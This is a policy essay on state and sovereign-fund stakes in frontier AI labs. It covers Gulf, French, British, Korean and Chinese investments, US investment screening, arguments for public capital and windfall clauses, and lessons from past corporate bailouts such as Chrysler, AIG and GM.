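The shares give their holders little control, since the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can together choose all seven of Anthropic's directors, and OpenAI's foundation appoints OpenAI's board. If all of MGX's 206 million shares were ordinary Class A shares, they would carry roughly 1% of the general votes. Even much larger stakes can carry no votes. Zinner puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, both in non-voting shares.

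A fund can also gain influence through the money it might invest later. In July 2025, *Wired* published a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek Gulf investment. Amodei wanted the investment to be purely financial, but warned that the prospect of more money in future rounds could give investors "soft power" over the company. Such influence is hard to document because it would show up mainly in things a lab chose not to do or say. No public evidence shows that a Gulf shareholder has changed a lab's safety tests or delayed a model. The risk is probably greater at OpenAI than at Anthropic, because OpenAI still depends on private funding rounds and has repeatedly returned to MGX for money, while Anthropic can now sell shares on the stock market.

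### France and Mistral

Mistral, based in Paris, is the best-known European developer of large AI models. The French state owns part of it through its investment bank, Bpifrance, which joined Mistral's first funding round in 2023 and has invested again since. Bpifrance's exact stake isn't public. When the Dutch company ASML bought about 11% of Mistral in September 2025, press reports described ASML as the largest shareholder, which implies that Bpifrance held less than that.

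Foreign investors have since bought more of Mistral. The company raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026), so the round's investors bought up to a seventh of it. South Korea's Samsung led the round. In *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, Boero (2026) asked how far this "French champion" still controlled its own capital, given its American, Asian and Gulf investors.

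Bpifrance has probably helped Mistral more by joining a data-centre project than by buying its shares. Bpifrance, Mistral and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX plan to develop up to three gigawatts of computing capacity, and Mistral will get priority access. The original plan was for 1.4 gigawatts on a site near Paris, according to The National (2026). France gets domestic capacity and a developer that can use it, though it relies on Abu Dhabi for some of the money.

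The French government has also defended Mistral's interests in Brussels. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral was lobbying for lighter rules at the time. Germany and Italy took the same position as France without owning part of Mistral, so the wish for a national champion seems to have been enough, even without a stake like Bpifrance's. The final Act still included binding rules for general-purpose models.

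### Britain, South Korea, Japan and India

The British government set aside up to £500 million in 2025 for its Sovereign AI programme, which buys shares in young British companies and gives some of them time on public supercomputers. The programme aims to keep promising companies in Britain. In April 2026, the government joined a $1.1 billion funding round for Ineffable Intelligence, a London lab founded by former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver. The programme is far too small to buy influence over the leading labs, since its whole budget would pay for less than 0.05% of Anthropic at the offer price.

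South Korea's state-owned Korea Development Bank led a $45 million investment in the model developer Upstage in August 2025. That month, the government chose Upstage as one of five teams in a contest to build a national AI model, with public chips and data as the prize. Upstage survived the first round of eliminations in January 2026. The state was both the judge and, through its bank, a part-owner of one contestant, though there is no evidence that the bank's shares affected the judging.

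The Korean government has also set up a fund of 150 trillion won (roughly $100 billion) for AI, chips and other strategic industries. Half of the money comes from bonds that the state guarantees. The guarantee covers loans to the fund, not loans to AI companies. If the fund bought shares in a lab that then failed, the fund would take the loss, and taxpayers would pay only if the fund could no longer repay its bonds.

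Japan has so far used shares and guarantees mainly to support chip makers. A 2025 law lets a government agency buy shares in advanced chip makers and guarantee their loans. The state has agreed to buy shares in Rapidus, including a golden share. Japanese model developers have mostly received subsidised computing, and India has helped its developers in a similar way. In 2025, India promised the start-up Sarvam six months' use of 4,096 advanced Nvidia chips to train a national model. Its AI support programme also allows the government to take shares in return for funding.

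### China's 1% shares

Chinese state investors come from several levels of government. In March 2025, state-backed investors from the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu took part in three funding rounds for the model developer Zhipu, worth at least 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) in total. City funds like these usually invest to attract jobs and research to their area. The central government launched a separate AI fund of 60 billion yuan the same year.

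A special management share is a small holding, usually 1%, that comes with a board seat or a say over certain decisions. In 2021, a company controlled by state bodies bought 1% of Beijing Douyin Information Service, a subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao AI models. One of the state investors was a fund set up by China's internet regulator. The stake cost 2 million yuan (about $300,000) and included the right to appoint one of three directors. In 2023, the regulator's fund also acquired 1% of a media subsidiary of Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models.

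These shares appear to serve mainly to supervise news and video. TikTok told US senators in 2022 that ByteDance's subsidiary had to sell the 1% to get a Chinese news licence. The state's director sits on the board of that subsidiary, not the parent company, and the other two directors can outvote them. Still, a state-appointed director hears about plans early and can object before the company carries them out.

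The Chinese state doesn't need these shares to influence the output of AI models, and nobody has shown that the shares change it. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required all public AI services in the country to uphold "core socialist values", whether or not the state has a director at the company. In early 2025, when DeepSeek belonged to its founder and his hedge fund, its chatbot would not answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings.

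| State investor | Developer | Known size | Formal influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | At least 1% | Few votes at most |
| MGX | OpenAI | Not public | Can't appoint the board |
| QIA (Qatar) | Anthropic | Not public | Few votes at most |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, now part of SpaceX | About 0.25% of SpaceX at the merger | Very little |
| Bpifrance (France) | Mistral | Under 11% in 2025 | No public special rights |
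| Sovereign AI (UK) | Ineffable Intelligence | Not public | No public special rights |
| Korea Development Bank | Upstage | Not public | No public special rights |
| Chinese state bodies | ByteDance subsidiary | 1% | One of three directors |

### What only a home government can do

The US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, fifteen days after QIA announced its latest purchase, and it did not need shares to do so. Qatar and Abu Dhabi, like the other shareholders, could not stop the shutdown. Fortune (2026) noted that this was the second time the federal government had blacklisted the company, and that investors had to ask whether its valuation accounted for that risk.

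A foreign government can regulate what a lab does in that government's territory. The UAE could refuse to let OpenAI run a data centre there, but it can't order OpenAI to stop training a model in Texas. A home government can inspect the lab's offices, restrict its exports, tax its profits and question its executives under oath. Owning shares would give the home government little more than part of the profits and perhaps earlier information.

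Government shareholdings can also add a conflict of interest. Suppose France owned a 5% stake in Mistral worth about €1 billion, and a new safety rule would reduce the company's value by 10%. The state would lose about €100 million on its shares, which is tiny for the French budget but could matter a great deal to the officials who manage the investment. Qatar doesn't write American safety law, so it has no such conflict there, though it can lobby against a rule as any investor can.

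### How governments screen foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its members include the departments of Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security. CFIUS can approve a deal, negotiate conditions or recommend that the president block it. It can also review a deal after it has closed, and the president can then order the investor to sell.

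CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American company. It can also review smaller investments in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets access to important non-public technical information, a board seat or observer, or a role in decisions about the technology or data beyond voting its shares. A frontier lab with hundreds of millions of users would probably be one of these companies because of its data alone.

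CFIUS generally cannot review a state fund's purchase of 1% of a lab if the fund gets only ordinary votes and financial reports, but it can if the fund also gets a board observer. If the fund acquires 25% of the votes and a single foreign government owns at least 49% of the fund, the parties must notify CFIUS at least 30 days before closing. If they don't, they can be fined as much as the deal is worth. Some purchases of much smaller stakes in critical technology companies also require notice.

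These rules give state funds a strong reason to remain passive, because a fund that asks for no special rights can invest billions of dollars without a long review. At Anthropic, the share structure also makes the 25% level almost unreachable. Class A shares carry at most 49.9% of the general votes, so a fund would need just over half of them. Buying Amazon's non-voting shares would bring a fund closer to 25%, because such shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's prospectus.

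CFIUS has already made one Gulf investor leave an AI company. The venture fund of Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, had led a $25 million investment in Rain AI, a chip start-up that Sam Altman also backed. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the fund had sold its shares after a CFIUS review. The deal's small size shows that CFIUS considers the technology as well as the amount invested.

Britain also requires government approval before anyone acquires more than 25% of a company doing certain AI work. France screens non-European investors who pass 25% of the votes in an unlisted company in a sensitive field, including AI. Samsung and the Gulf investors could therefore each hold up to 25% of the votes in Mistral without needing permission under that rule.

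Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that the United States plans to speed up reviews for frequent foreign investors by vetting them in advance, and that this should start in 2027. Gulf funds would be obvious candidates because they often invest in American technology. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would restrict American investment in certain foreign technology companies.

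A foreign state can also gain influence over a lab in ways that investment review doesn't cover. If OpenAI came to depend on a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the UAE could put pressure on it even if MGX sold all its shares. Advanced American chips need an export licence to go to the UAE, and the US government can refuse the licence or attach security conditions to it. This gives the US government more control over the data centre than a review of MGX's shareholding would.

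## Is frontier AI important enough to justify public capital?

Public capital is useful only if it pays for something worthwhile that private investors would not fund. Most arguments for investing public money in frontier labs start from AI's importance to national security or the economy, but a company can make something vital and still raise all the money it needs privately.

In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Jonathan Hillman, who tracks the US government's shareholdings at the Council on Foreign Relations, described to Patterson and Mallaby a two-part test for government investment. The industry should be strategically important, and it should suffer from a market failure or a lack of private capital. A market failure occurs when people acting in their own interest don't do something that would be worth more to society than it cost, often because others would get the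 benefits.

Rare-earth mining passes this test fairly easily. The armed forces need the metals, but China sells them so cheaply that American mines struggle to attract investors. Quantum computing is a less clear case. Hillman thinks its uncertain timetable discourages investors, but Mallaby points out that Google's parent company already spends almost $1 billion a year on it.

Frontier AI is strategically important too, but most of its developers do not seem short of money. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in November 2026. A public investment of $10 billion would equal about five days of the capital spending that the four largest cloud companies planned for the year.

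OpenAI has more trouble raising money. Mallaby argued that it had raised only about a third of the $122 billion it announced in its last big funding round, and it has since had to lower its asking valuation. But this is a disagreement about what OpenAI is worth, and the company could probably raise more at a lower valuation. That would hurt existing shareholders, but it wouldn't be a market failure unless OpenAI's spending also brought the public large benefits that no investor could charge for.

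*America Incorporated* (2025), from the foreign-policy think tank FPRI, describes an increasingly influential view in Washington that subsidising a company without taking a share of its gains is inefficient. This is a good reason to ask for shares in return for a subsidy that the government has to pay anyway, but it doesn't justify subsidising a company that can manage without one.

### Military and intelligence value

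The best-known case for government leadership of AI is *IV. The Project*, part of the online essay series *Situational Awareness*, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He started from the premise that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would be a decisive military technology. He argued that start-ups couldn't protect it from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should have sole command of something so powerful. He thought regulation would be too slow, because officials would face life-or-death decisions while the situation changed every week. He concluded that the US government would have to take charge, and expected some form of national project by 2027 or 2028.

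*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) noted that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work).

Aschenbrenner expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily. He thought this project could proceed without nationalisation, perhaps through an arrangement like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which build aircraft for it under contract. By December 2026, private investors were paying for the chips and the labs were still competing. The government had become more involved, as he predicted, but mainly through an export order, requests to delay releases and promises of early access.

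The argument about spies does rest on a market failure. Suppose spies have a 30% chance of stealing a lab's best model, and $2 billion of extra security would cut this to 10%. A theft would cost the lab $5 billion in lost sales and the rest of the country $50 billion, for example through cyberattacks. On average, the extra security would save the country as a whole $11 billion, but only $1 billion of that would go to the lab, so the lab has no commercial reason to pay for it.

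Buying $2 billion of the lab's shares wouldn't solve this problem. The lab could then afford the security, but paying for it would still lose the lab $1 billion, and its managers would have the same reason as before to spend the money on chips instead. A security rule for all labs, or a contract that paid for the protection, would change their decision. Only a government can supply some of what Aschenbrenner wanted, such as help from intelligence agencies and physical protection of data centres, but it can do so without owning any of the company.

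The armed forces can also buy access to the models. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That is about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and a customer that small can't expect a lab to reorganise its business around military needs. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in a dispute that grew out of the company's limits on military uses of Claude rather than a shortage of money. A much larger contract or a priority order under the Defense Production Act would do more to secure supply than a non-voting 5% stake.

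### Competition with China

Supporters of public investment also argue that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, and that its labs need more capital to do so. Many people who accept the first claim could reasonably doubt the second.

China's best models are close behind America's. Many are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the benchmark scores of open-weight models with earlier scores of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap in cyberattack and defence skills, where the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. Both comparisons cover only released models,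 so they would understate the American lead if American labs were holding back something much stronger.

It's not clear that more money would extend American labs' lead of a few months over Chinese developers. The labs already have access to enormous sums, and Chinese developers can learn from an American advance by reading published research, training their own models on the outputs of American ones, or stealing the models. Controls on advanced chips and better security deal with these problems more directly than extra capital would. It might even help both sides if the results leaked quickly.

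The case for public support of American open-weight models is better. A company that gives its model away can't charge most of the people who benefit from it, so private investors may finance too few such models. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the closed models and China's Kimi 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. If American companies and researchers build on Chinese models because no good American alternative exists, the government could support one with a grant or free time on public computers. But attackers could also download it and remove its safeguards, so the government would first have to decide which abilities were safe to release.

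In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* presented a view of AI that weighs against Aschenbrenner's national project. Two of them had argued the year before, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI was transformative in the way electricity was, not something like a separate species. They still expect AI to improve quickly and change society profoundly, but think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations adapt than by what the models can do. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they argue that society needs resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and failures, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks.

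Aschenbrenner wanted the government to protect a decisive American lead and keep the technology from hostile states. The evidence on open-weight models better fits the later view of Kapoor and colleagues, since a hospital can't assume that attackers will lack a new tool for more than a few months. Aschenbrenner could reply that the lead is short because the government didn't secure the labs in time. Neither position supports buying shares, however. Aschenbrenner's argument favors control and secrecy, while Kapoor and colleagues' suggests that public money would achieve more in hospitals, power companies and government agencies than in a lab's next training run.

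### Dependence on a few suppliers

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that power, transport and communications networks increasingly need AI to operate, and that a handful of private companies provide most of it. A model failure at a bank might cause an unnecessary fraud alert, while one at a water company could cut off the water supply. Some people conclude that the government should help finance the AI suppliers.

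Neither the supplier nor its customer bears all the losses from an outage, which is a market failure. A water company that loses its AI system might lose only a few days' revenue while a whole town goes without water, so the company has too little reason to pay for a backup. Giving the supplier more capital doesn't correct this. Pendleton and colleagues want infrastructure operators to adopt established resilience practices while changing course is still affordable. A regulator could require a water company to keep a second supplier and staff who can run the pumps by hand.

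Anthropic's customers faced a small version of this problem in June 2026, when the government's export order took two models offline. Neither more capital nor a government shareholder would have protected them. Customers with another lab's model ready, or an open-weight model on their own computers, could have kept working.

A public stake could make the dependence worse. If the government owned part of only one lab, it might favour that lab's products, and so might companies hoping for good relations with the White House. The American Action Forum adds that if the government had representatives on the boards of several labs, it would have reason to manage the whole industry instead of encouraging the labs to compete. For the same reason, US antitrust law generally bars one person from being a director of two competing companies. Shares without votes or board seats would largely avoid this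 danger. Customers might depend on a lab so heavily that the government must rescue it, but that is a separate question, because a rescue can keep the service running without saving the shareholders.

### Research that benefits everyone else

Companies tend to spend too little on research whose benefits they can't keep for themselves. If a lab published a cheap way to tell whether a model was lying, every other lab could use it, and the public would gain far more than the lab earned. The same is true of much basic science and of tests for dangerous abilities. This underinvestment is the clearest market failure, and private capital can be lacking for such work even in an industry that raises hundreds of billions of dollars.

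Buying shares is still a poor way to pay for it. The money goes into the lab's general budget, and its managers have a strong incentive to spend it on research that increases profits. A grant can pay for a specific project and require the lab or university to publish the results. The government can also give researchers time on public computers, as the United States has done since 2024 through its National AI Research Resource pilot. A $1 billion grant programme could support a thousand projects at $1 million each, while the same money would have bought less than 0.07% of Anthropic at its offer price.

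Officials awarding grants may choose weak projects, and researchers may need to study a model that only a frontier lab has. The government could address the second problem by making access for outside researchers a condition of the grant, or by requiring it by law. It might need to own part of a research organisation if private investors wouldn't fund one at all, but the leading labs readily attract private investment.

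### Who should share the gains?

The case for public ownership is different if its purpose is to share the labs' profits. AI may replace many workers and raise company owners' incomes. Ownership is already very unequal in the United States, where the richest 1% hold nearly a third of all wealth and the bottom half about 2.5%, according to Mallaby. A public holding would give everyone a share of profits that might otherwise go mostly to the rich.

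This argument doesn't depend on a market failure or on a lab needing money. It is a much stronger argument for a gift of shares than for a purchase. If the government borrowed $75 billion to buy 5% of Anthropic at the offer price, it would own $75 billion in shares and owe $75 billion. At October's 5.3% rate on ten-year Treasury bonds, it would owe about $4 billion a year in interest, and the public would gain only if the shares earned more than that.

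Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public shareholdings overlook their "civic dividends", or benefits to democracy. The argument would be more convincing if citizens had some say over the shares, which a small non-voting stake wouldn't give them. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) distinguishes ownership arrangements that spread AI's gains from those that strengthen public oversight. A government that wants only the gains can get them without owning shares.

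One is a profits tax. Another is a windfall clause, a contract in which a company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed one for AI developers and suggested rates that rise with a company's profits as a share of world economic output. The company would give away nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

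The table compares a clause at these rates with a donated 5% stake and an extra 5% tax on profits. It assumes that world output is $120 trillion a year and that the lab already pays the 21% US corporate tax.

| Public's yearly share | Lab earns no profit | Lab earns $200bn | Lab earns $2.4tn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% stake (share of profit after tax) | $0 | $7.9bn | $95bn |
| Extra 5% profits tax | $0 | $10bn | $120bn |
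| Windfall clause | $0 | $0.8bn | $251bn |

A lab with a profit of $200 billion would be among the most profitable companies in the world, but the clause would collect very little from it. At a profit of $2.4 trillion, or 2% of world output, the clause would bring in more than twice as much as the tax. The clause is meant for a future in which one company earns a large part of the world's income, and companies may be willing to sign it because they think that future is unlikely. If shareholders saw a 1% chance of a $2.4 trillion profit in some year, the clause would cost them an expected $2.5 billion for that year. Giving away 5% of Anthropic would cost its shareholders $75 billion immediately.

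The clause would also be the hardest of the three to enforce. By the time it mattered, the company would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world and might find a way out of its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this danger and accept that democratic governments have a better claim than a private fund to decide who gets the money. They see the clause as a supplement to taxes. The clause's main attraction is that it can benefit people in every country. Dividing $251 billion equally among about 8.2 billion people would give each person roughly $31, while an American fund could pay each US household about $1,860.

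The stake and the tax would bring in similar amounts, but at different times. The government would collect the tax in cash every year, but would get cash from shares only through dividends or sales. Shares can be valuable long before a company makes a profit, however. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, yet 5% of the company was worth $75 billion at the offer price two months later. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), which models how to compensate workers whom AI displaces, found that a profits tax can't fund this compensation alone in the early years because AI companies' profits are still too small. A donated stake could provide some money sooner if the government sold it gradually, though large sales would push down the price.

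If the lab never makes a profit, none of the three produces any income, and a government that bought its shares could also lose what it paid for them.

An unprofitable lab might still have created a lot of wealth. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, discuss the fear that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity, like wheat or steel, that earns its producers little. Suppose a lab could charge $100 billion for a service that cost $60 billion to provide, but competition forced the price down to $60 billion. The lab would make no profit, and its customers would save $40 billion. A public fund that owned part of the lab would get none of that saving. If the customers were businesses and kept the saving as profit, a 5% tax on all corporate profits would collect $2 billion of it.

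The main advantage of a broad profits tax over a stake is that nobody has to guess which companies will end up with the gains. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the labs themselves may want government shareholders as insurance against Chinese competition, regulation and disappointing profits. If so, the public should be wary of relying on the labs' shares for income.

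Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, also point out practical advantages of a tax. Governments already know how to collect taxes, and the US Senate can pass a tax bill with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other laws need 60 of its 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. A tax could also pay for the inspectors and technical staff that regulators lack. However, companies may move profits to countries with lower taxes, and a tax limited to AI businesses would require a definition of AI, which is difficult to write. A general profits tax needs no such definition, but it also falls on companies that have gained nothing from AI.

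Mallaby estimated that even 5% of the 12 largest American companies involved in AI, including Apple, would come to a one-time payment of a little under $20,000 for each American under 18. A government that expected mass unemployment would need much broader taxes and regular payments. A donated stake could help fund those payments, but it would be unwise to make it the main source of income.

### Would allies trust a lab that Washington partly owned?

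Foreign customers might be reluctant to use a lab partly owned by the US government. Quartz called this "the Huawei problem in reverse". The United States restricted the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and urged its allies to keep Huawei's equipment out of their networks, because it feared that the Chinese government could use the equipment for spying or sabotage. European officials could have the same concern about the US government if a partly state-owned OpenAI ran their hospitals' software.

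Huawei's history suggests that state shareholding may not be foreign governments' main concern. Huawei says its employees own it, and American officials worried mainly about China's legal and political power over it. The US government has similar power over American labs, and its June 2026 order against Anthropic probably gave allies more reason for concern than a passive 5% holding would. According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called at that month's G7 summit for an American-led coalition on model access as well as AI rules, chips and safety.

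Allies sometimes buy from companies that another government partly owns. France, Germany and Spain together own about a quarter of Airbus, yet American airlines buy its aircraft and the US Army flies its helicopters. But an airline can inspect and maintain an aircraft it has bought, whereas a lab can change or withdraw a model overnight. A European government might therefore worry more about a golden share that let the US government decide which countries got new models than about ordinary shares held by an independently managed fund.

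Allies could also object to how a public fund would divide the gains. If a British company paid OpenAI for a service that replaced some of its staff, part of the profit would go to American households, while Britain would have to support the workers who lost their jobs. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) argues that a country that imports its AI can't easily reach these profits through ordinary wealth or corporate taxes, and recommends a levy on the payments as they leave the country. An American fund might make such levies more popular abroad, and the levies would reduce the value of the fund's shares.

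## What happened when governments backed companies before?

Governments have often put money into private companies, usually to stop them from failing. In the mid-1930s, a US federal agency called the Reconstruction Finance Corporation owned stakes in about half of the country's banks. Since the 1950s, the US government has held shares mostly during temporary bailouts, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. The Intel deal of August 2025 was different because Intel could still pay its debts.

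The table compares the main cases. The amounts aren't adjusted for inflation or for the risk that taxpayers took, so a gain doesn't prove that the state got a fair price.

| Company | Support | The state's share of any success | Financial result for the state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rolls-Royce, 1971 | Nationalisation | All of it | Sold in 1987 for about £1.36bn |
| Lockheed, 1971 | Guarantee of up to $250m | Fees only | About $31m in fees |
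| Chrysler, 1979 | Guarantee of up to $1.5bn | Fees and warrants | $311m from the warrants, plus fees |
| AIG, 2008 | Up to $182bn in loans and share purchases | Interest and most of the shares | Gain of $22.7bn |
| General Motors, 2008–09 | $49.5bn in loans and share purchases | 61% of the shares | Loss of about $10.5bn |
| Solyndra, 2009 | $535m guarantee | Interest only | Loss of about $528m |
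| Tesla, 2010 | $465m loan | Interest, and warrants that lapsed on early repayment | Repaid with interest |
| Intel, 2025 | $8.9bn in grants exchanged for shares | 9.9% of the shares | Paper gain of about $16bn |

### Rolls-Royce and Lockheed

In 1968, Rolls-Royce agreed to supply a new engine, the RB211, for Lockheed's TriStar airliner at a fixed price. It expected development to cost about £65 million, but by late 1970 that estimate had doubled, and each engine would cost more to build than Lockheed had agreed to pay. Rolls-Royce collapsed in February 1971. Britain's Conservative government had come to office opposed to rescuing failing companies, but it nationalised the engine business within weeks because the air force and many airlines depended on it. The old company's shareholders and creditors had to wait for whatever the receiver could recover.

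The new state company hadn't signed the ruinous contract, so it could demand a higher price for the engines. But Lockheed was close to bankruptcy itself after losses on military contracts, and the TriStar had no other engine. Britain agreed to continue the RB211 only if the US government made sure Lockheed survived to buy it.

Lockheed's 24 banks had already lent it $400 million and refused to lend more without a government guarantee. In August 1971, Congress approved one for up to $250 million, by a single vote in the Senate and three in the House. The government's claim on Lockheed's collateral ranked ahead of the banks' claims from their older loans, and a board of three senior officials supervised the company's borrowing. Lockheed borrowed up to $245 million under the guarantee, repaid it all by 1977 and paid about $31 million in fees.

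Those fees look like a profit only because Lockheed survived. If a default had cost the government 60% of the loan, as in the earlier example of a $10 billion guarantee, the loss would have been $147 million. The $31 million in fees would have covered the expected loss only if the chance of default was below about 17%. Banks that refused to lend Lockheed more money probably thought the chance was higher.

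Lockheed remained a major defence contractor, but it sold only 250 TriStars, lost about $2.5 billion on them and stopped making airliners. The RB211 led to a family of engines that made Rolls-Royce one of the world's main suppliers to airlines. The British state sold Rolls-Royce in 1987 for about £1.36 billion, of which about £280 million went to the company itself. Prices had risen about fivefold since 1971, so £1.36 billion was worth about £270 million in 1971 money. The government kept a golden share to limit foreign control.

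Supervision of Lockheed was also less thorough than it looked. In 1975, the company admitted that it had paid at least $22 million to foreign officials and political organisations to help sell its aircraft, some of it while the guarantee was in force. The guarantee board had been monitoring Lockheed's cash and collateral, which didn't reveal the bribes.

Like both companies, an AI lab signs enormous contracts years before it knows its costs and revenue. It also depends on other companies, as they did, so a government that guaranteed a lab's debts might find that the lab couldn't operate unless a data-centre developer or a chip supplier survived too, possibly in another country. The reason for the rescue applies less strongly to AI labs, because many users of one AI model could switch to another, while an air force can't easily change the engines in its aircraft.

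### Chrysler's warrants

Chrysler lost about $1.1 billion in 1979, a record for an American company at the time. It had too many large cars in stock when petrol prices rose, and banks wouldn't refinance it. Congress authorised up to $1.5 billion in loan guarantees that December, mainly to protect jobs. Under the law, workers, banks, suppliers, dealers and local governments had to provide about $2 billion in concessions and new finance before Chrysler could borrow.

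Chrysler borrowed $1.2 billion. In return for the government's guarantee, the Treasury received fees and warrants to buy 14.4 million shares at $13 each, above the market price. The company closed plants, cut tens of thousands of jobs and brought out smaller cars. By 1983 it had recovered enough to repay the loans seven years early. It then asked the Treasury to give up the warrants. The Treasury auctioned them instead, and Chrysler bought them for $311 million.

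The warrants paid the government far better than Lockheed's fees had. If a default had cost 60% of the $1.2 billion, the $311 million would have covered the expected loss as long as the chance of default was no higher than about 30%. The warrants also cost Chrysler almost nothing while it was short of cash.

Chrysler had other government help besides the guarantee. From 1981, Japan limited its car exports to the United States under American pressure, which let Chrysler charge more. We therefore can't tell from Chrysler's recovery what the guarantee achieved alone. Chrysler failed again in 2009, and the Treasury lost about $1.3 billion on a second rescue.

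The concessions would be the easiest part for an AI rescue to copy. A lab's suppliers, landlords and investors would lose a lot if it failed, so a government could withhold support until they accepted lower payments or put in more money. Chrysler also had factories and unsold cars that were useful as collateral, whereas a lab that leases its chips has much less to pledge.

### AIG and General Motors

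The insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps, contracts to cover other firms' losses on bonds. When mortgage bonds collapsed in 2008, its customers demanded tens of billions of dollars in collateral that it didn't have. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion that September, at an interest rate about 8.5 percentage points above what banks charged each other, and took a stake of almost 80%, which shareholders later challenged in court. With later loans and share purchases, the government's commitment peaked at about $182 billion.

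AIG sold large businesses to repay the money, and the Treasury sold its last shares in December 2012. The Treasury calculated that it and the Federal Reserve had gained a combined $22.7 billion. But the Congressional Budget Office recorded a loss of about $15 billion on the AIG part of the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the rescue fund that Congress created in 2008. The two figures are compatible because the budget office left out the Federal Reserve's loans and the shares the Federal Reserve had obtained, which produced the profit.

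Taxpayers gained from the AIG rescue, but the banks on the other side of AIG's contracts did not share the losses. They received the full value of about $62 billion in swaps, partly in cash and partly by keeping collateral they already held. TARP's special inspector general criticised the Federal Reserve for making little effort to negotiate a discount. AIG's shareholders lost most of their investment, but full payment gave the banks less reason to be careful when dealing with similar companies in future.

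General Motors (GM) ran out of cash in the same crisis, when car sales collapsed and nobody would lend to it. The Treasury put in $49.5 billion, first as emergency loans and then to finance GM's bankruptcy in mid-2009. In exchange for most of the money, it received 61% of the shares in a new, smaller GM. The old shareholders lost everything, and bondholders received about a tenth of the new company plus warrants. The government forced out the chief executive, and GM closed factories and dropped several brands. The Treasury sold its last shares in December 2013, having recovered about $39 billion in total.

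The US government lost $10.5 billion keeping GM and its suppliers working through the worst recession in decades. Whether that was good value depends on how many jobs would have disappeared without the rescue, which nobody could observe. But private lenders had stopped financing even sound companies, so the case that GM needed public money is much stronger than it would be for an AI lab in a normal market.

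Owning most of GM didn't give the government early warning of a serious safety defect. In February 2014, GM began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags, a fault some of its engineers had known about for years. The company's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. In 2010, while the Treasury was GM's largest shareholder, the federal car-safety regulator had looked at complaints about the airbags and seen no reason to investigate. Inquiries blamed poor analysis at the regulator and failures inside GM, and found no evidence that the shareholding had influenced the regulator.

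A lab employs far fewer people than GM did, so saving jobs would be a weaker reason to rescue one. AIG is a closer match because its failure would have spread to other companies through its contracts. But AIG had to hand over cash under those contracts as soon as markets fell, whereas most of a lab's payments fall due over many years, so officials would have more time to decide whether to rescue it.

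### What the Energy Department gave up on Tesla

The next two cases come from the Energy Department's lending for new technologies. In September 2009, the department guaranteed a $535 million loan for Solyndra, a California solar panel maker. Another federal body, the Federal Financing Bank, supplied the money, so taxpayers carried the whole risk. Solyndra's panels didn't need silicon, which was expensive when the company applied. Silicon prices then collapsed, and Chinese manufacturers sold silicon panels for much less than Solyndra could sell its own.

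When Solyndra ran short of cash, the Energy Department agreed in early 2011 that investors who lent the company another $75 million would be repaid before part of the government's own claim. The rule against putting other lenders first was meant to prevent this, but the department's lawyers decided that it applied only when a guarantee was first signed. Solyndra went bankrupt that September after drawing about $528 million, and the government recovered almost nothing. The department's inspector general concluded in 2015 that Solyndra had given officials misleading information about its sales, and that the department had felt pressure to approve loans quickly and hadn't checked the company's statements well enough.

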